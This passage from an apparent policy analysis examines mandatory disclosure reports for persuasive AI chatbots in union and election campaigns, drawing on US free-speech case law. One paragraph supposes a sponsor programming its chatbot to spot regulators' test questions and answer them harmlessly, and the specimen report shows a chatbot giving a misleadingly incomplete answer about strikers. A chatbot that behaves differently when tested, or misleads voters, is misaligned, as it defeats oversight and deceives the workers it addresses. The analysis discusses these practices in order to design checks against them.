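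Lin's proposal for Canada treats instructions similarly, and would also have sponsors record where the chatbot operates and which AI service it uses. The public statement of purpose is probably the most useful added field, because revealing a chatbot's instructions reduced persuasion so much in the UK notice experiment.

The form should require facts rather than judgments, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) recommend for AI laws generally in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. Sponsors could be required to report how many people used a chatbot, but requiring them to say whether it was manipulative would make them characterise their own speech in the government's terms. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

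Investigators could read a random sample of 400 conversations to estimate the share containing a particular false claim to within about five percentage points, whether the chatbot had held 10,000 conversations or a million. To inform the public without publishing anyone's private messages, an official could ask every reported chatbot the same 20 questions and publish the answers. A sponsor could program its chatbot to recognise those questions and give harmless answers, so the official would have to vary the wording and use ordinary accounts.

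### When, and with what penalty

To inform people before they vote, a workable schedule might require a first report within two days of the chatbot's launch, an update a week before the vote and a final report a month after it. A sponsor that launched its chatbot in the week before the vote would have to report within 24 hours.

Employers could object that this would reveal their strategy to the union during a campaign. The objection has some force for the full instructions, which is another reason to keep them off the public form. It has less force for the chatbot's purpose and arguments, since any worker can show those to the union.

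The law also needs fines, which the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found missing from the present system. Fines based on spending would be too small, since 10% of a $1,000 computing bill is $100. But charging for each unreported conversation could be ruinous. At Washington State's maximum of $10,000 per violation, 10,000 conversations would cost $100 million. Meta's case involved only a few hundred advertisements, yet the justices disagreed about how to count violations, and three of the nine thought the penalty unconstitutionally excessive.

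A daily fine for each late report is more predictable. At $2,000 a day, an employer that filed a report 30 days late would owe $60,000. That would matter to most employers but hardly to Amazon, so repeated or deliberate failures to report on time would need a higher rate.

### A specimen report

In this invented report, a hospital group hires a consultant to write instructions for a chatbot and run it in the staff app, where it speaks with 5,000 workers before a union vote on April 8.

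| Field | Entry | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Example Hospitals | Both forms |
| Paid to Example Consulting | $57,000 | Both forms |
| Paid for software and computing | $13,070 | Both forms |
| Period of use | March 10 to April 7 | Extended form only |
| Workers who used the chatbot | 5,000 of 6,000 eligible to vote | Extended form only |
| Conversations | 14,400, including 5,760 in the last week | Extended form only |
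| Model | A commercial model supplied through a software firm | Extended form only |
| Purpose | To answer questions about the vote and persuade workers to reject the union | Extended form only |
| Notice to workers | "AI assistant", with no mention of the purpose | Extended form only |
| Answer to a test question about strikes | The hospital may permanently replace strikers | Extended form only |

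A reader of the money-only form would learn that the hospital spent $70,070 and whom it paid. The reader would naturally then compare the consultant's $57,000 fee with the $3,800 a day that Prime Healthcare agreed to pay. At that rate, the fee buys 15 days, or about 360 conversations of 20 minutes each, while the chatbot held 40 times as many.

The extended form gives the true scale and shows that five-sixths of the electorate used a chatbot that did not disclose its purpose. The test answer is materially incomplete because it omits that US law forbids employers from permanently replacing workers who strike over the employer's unfair labour practices. A union that saw the answer could correct it before the vote.

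The difference is greater if the hospital's own staff do all the work under a licence the hospital already has. The only new bill might then be about $1,070 for computing, and a form that covers only spending, with a $5,000 threshold, would not apply. The entries about use and purpose would not change.

The April 1 update would cover 8,640 conversations, and workers would not see the other 5,760 until the final report. The figures would also not show how many votes the chatbot changed, because no form can measure that.

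### What the US Constitution allows

American courts usually judge campaign disclosure laws under exacting scrutiny, which requires the government to show a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important interest. Since 2021 the law must also be narrowly tailored to that interest, though it need not be the least restrictive option.

*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) is the best precedent for a spending report. The Supreme Court upheld a reporting requirement for people who spent as little as $100 a year on independent campaigning, and left the exact threshold to Congress. It also allowed exemptions for groups that could show a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals. A reporting requirement for AI persuasion should include the same exemption.

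In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. The state had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out leaflets against a school tax, some of them without her name. The Court distinguished the ban from the spending reports it had upheld in *Buckley*, because a record of spending reveals less about a person's views than a signed leaflet does. An individual with a homemade chatbot is in much the same position as McIntyre, so the case supports setting a minimum audience size for disclosure rules. It also supports requiring reports to an agency rather than a name in every message.

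In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate campaign spending, but eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules, even for advertisements that named a candidate without urging a vote. A sponsor therefore could not avoid a well-drafted reporting requirement just by instructing its chatbot never to say "vote for".

*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) limits how much the government may collect. California required charities to give the state attorney general the names of their major donors, in confidence. The Court found that the state collected names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to start investigations, and it struck down the requirement. The ruling is a strong reason to have sponsors keep instructions and conversation logs until an investigator needs them, instead of filing everything in advance.

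Duties on platforms are riskier. In *The Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with newspapers that had challenged a Maryland law requiring websites with at least 100,000 monthly visitors to publish who bought each political advertisement and for how much. The court reasoned that candidates will usually put up with the paperwork because they want to win, while websites can avoid it by selling the space to other advertisers. Google had already stopped taking political advertisements in the state. The newspapers did not challenge the parallel duties on the advertisements' buyers.

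The same court had upheld labour law's reporting requirements for anti-union consultants in *Master Printers of America v. Donovan* (1984). Together, the two cases support placing the duty to disclose on sponsors and the firms they hire, and requiring AI providers only to keep records.

Washington's law survived partly because Meta never quantified the burden of complying with it. The state's expert estimated that adding the missing details to the company's archive would cost about $200,000, while Meta's expert said some costs could not be quantified precisely. Only three justices applied exacting scrutiny, and three others upheld the law under a more lenient test. On November 13, Meta filed its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), asking the US Supreme Court to hear the case. A Washington judge has paused the order requiring full compliance, according to Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of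 Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*.

Meta also relies on *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, a June 2026 decision in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. The majority wrote that preventing corruption is the only aim that can justify campaign finance restrictions. If that applied to disclosure, reports on union votes and ballot measures would lose their main justification, because those votes involve no candidate to corrupt. But the case was about a spending limit, and the majority relied on disclosure as one of the less restrictive tools that made the limit unnecessary. Meta's reading therefore seems a stretch, though the present Court might be open to it.

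### Recent rulings on AI disclosure

Courts have been hostile to compulsory labels on AI-made political content. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. The law let satirists publish such content with a disclaimer, but the judge found that the disclaimer drowned out their message, according to AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*. Hawaii lost a similar case in January 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). In Minnesota, the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend a deepfake law, but only because the politician challenging it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026).

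A spending report avoids much of this problem because it does not change the message. Notices shown with a chatbot are more open to legal challenge. A sentence naming the sponsor takes up little of a long conversation, but a warning large enough to crowd out the chatbot's answers might be struck down.

California has done better with a law that requires AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) explains. The AI company xAI sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He reasoned that the summaries help customers compare products, so he treated them as commercial speech, which gets less First Amendment protection. But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and the company has appealed.

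Bernal distinguished between a law that makes a company address the public directly and one that makes it report to the government.

*Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that under Ninth Circuit precedent, a requirement to speak to the public generally faces strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive, unless the speech is commercial. An employer's argument against a union is probably not commercial speech. It is therefore legally safer to require employers to file a report with an agency, which then publishes it, than to make them post the same facts on their own websites.

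Unions should also have to file the report, on the same terms. If only those running anti-union chatbots had to file, the rule would look like viewpoint discrimination, the kind of speech regulation courts are least likely to uphold.

### The case against reporting

Critics' most serious concern is harassment. A searchable public record lasts for years, and anyone can use it to organise a boycott or find the engineer who built an unpopular group's chatbot. People who expect this may decide not to speak, and they will never bring a case to court. The exemption in *Buckley* offers a new group limited protection, because it has no history of threats to show a judge. The Fourth Circuit also worried that a state that asks about the audience might later ask for the names of donors.

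A form that names organisations but leaves out employees, volunteers and donors would partly address this concern, and Congress can write those limits into the statute. Some sponsors will still face hostility for lawful views. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the audience gains from disclosure, and the gain is clearer when a hospital addresses its own nurses than when a small group addresses strangers.

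Small groups, like small campaigns, would bear more of the burden. A charity using a free model, for example, might have to build its own software to keep the required logs. A high threshold for public campaigns would exempt most of these groups. A simple form would help the rest, although legislators tend to add fields over time.

Critics are largely right that spending reports would miss covert and foreign actors. Maryland passed its law to combat foreign interference, yet the state conceded that Russian operatives had worked mainly through unpaid posts. Supporters can reply that failing to file is easier to prove than deception, but this helps only after investigators have found the sponsor. Legislators should not present spending reports as a defence against foreign interference.

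Finally, legislators may pass a disclosure law instead of rules on deception and claim to have dealt with AI persuasion. A sponsor could then file its reports on time while its chatbot goes on misleading people. In union campaigns, even an accurate record of a chatbot's falsehoods might lead to no penalty, because since 1982 the National Labor Relations Board has generally declined to overturn votes over misleading campaign claims. Publishing the chatbot's test answers would at least let the other side respond.

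### Other ways to regulate AI persuasion

| Approach | What it handles best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending report with details of use | Lawful campaigns by identifiable sponsors | Sponsors willing to hide |
| Notice in the conversation | Telling people the chatbot's purpose as they use it | Amounts, scale and dishonest sponsors |
| Ban on deceptive conduct | Impersonation and harmful false claims, whatever they cost | One-sided persuasion that is accurate |
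| Duties on AI providers | Sponsors that use hosted models | Openly available models |

Bans on deception address the harm more directly than disclosure does. In 2024, EPIC asked the Federal Communications Commission to restrict the knowing broadcast of deceptive AI content, as it already restricts hoaxes about crimes and catastrophes. But broad bans have fared badly in court. In the Hawaii ruling, the court suggested relying on counter-speech and on laws against defamation or actual harm, according to the compliance firm State and Federal Communications (2026). *Don't California My Arizona*, an article from the law firm Holtzman Vogel, recommends Arizona's narrower approach, which targets fraudulent deepfakes of candidates and leaves satire alone.

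Liability for false answers is another possibility. Lin cites a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website chatbot. The passenger had lost a specific sum of money. A voter who believes a false claim about a candidate has no comparable loss to recover, so this remedy suits commercial chatbots better than political ones.

A law could require providers to refuse to run persuasive chatbots, verify the customers who build them, or keep the chatbots' instructions for a set period. These duties would reach in-house teams that never hire a consultant. But refusal would block lawful campaigning, and OpenAI's inconsistent enforcement of its own limits shows how hard such limits are to apply. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's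 *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). A duty to keep records is more modest and would probably be easier to defend.

These approaches work better together than as substitutes. In the hospital example, a notice would tell the nurse that the chatbot is arguing for management, and the report would show how many of her colleagues had used it. If the chatbot threatened her job, existing labour law would apply, and the provider's records could help prove what it had told her.
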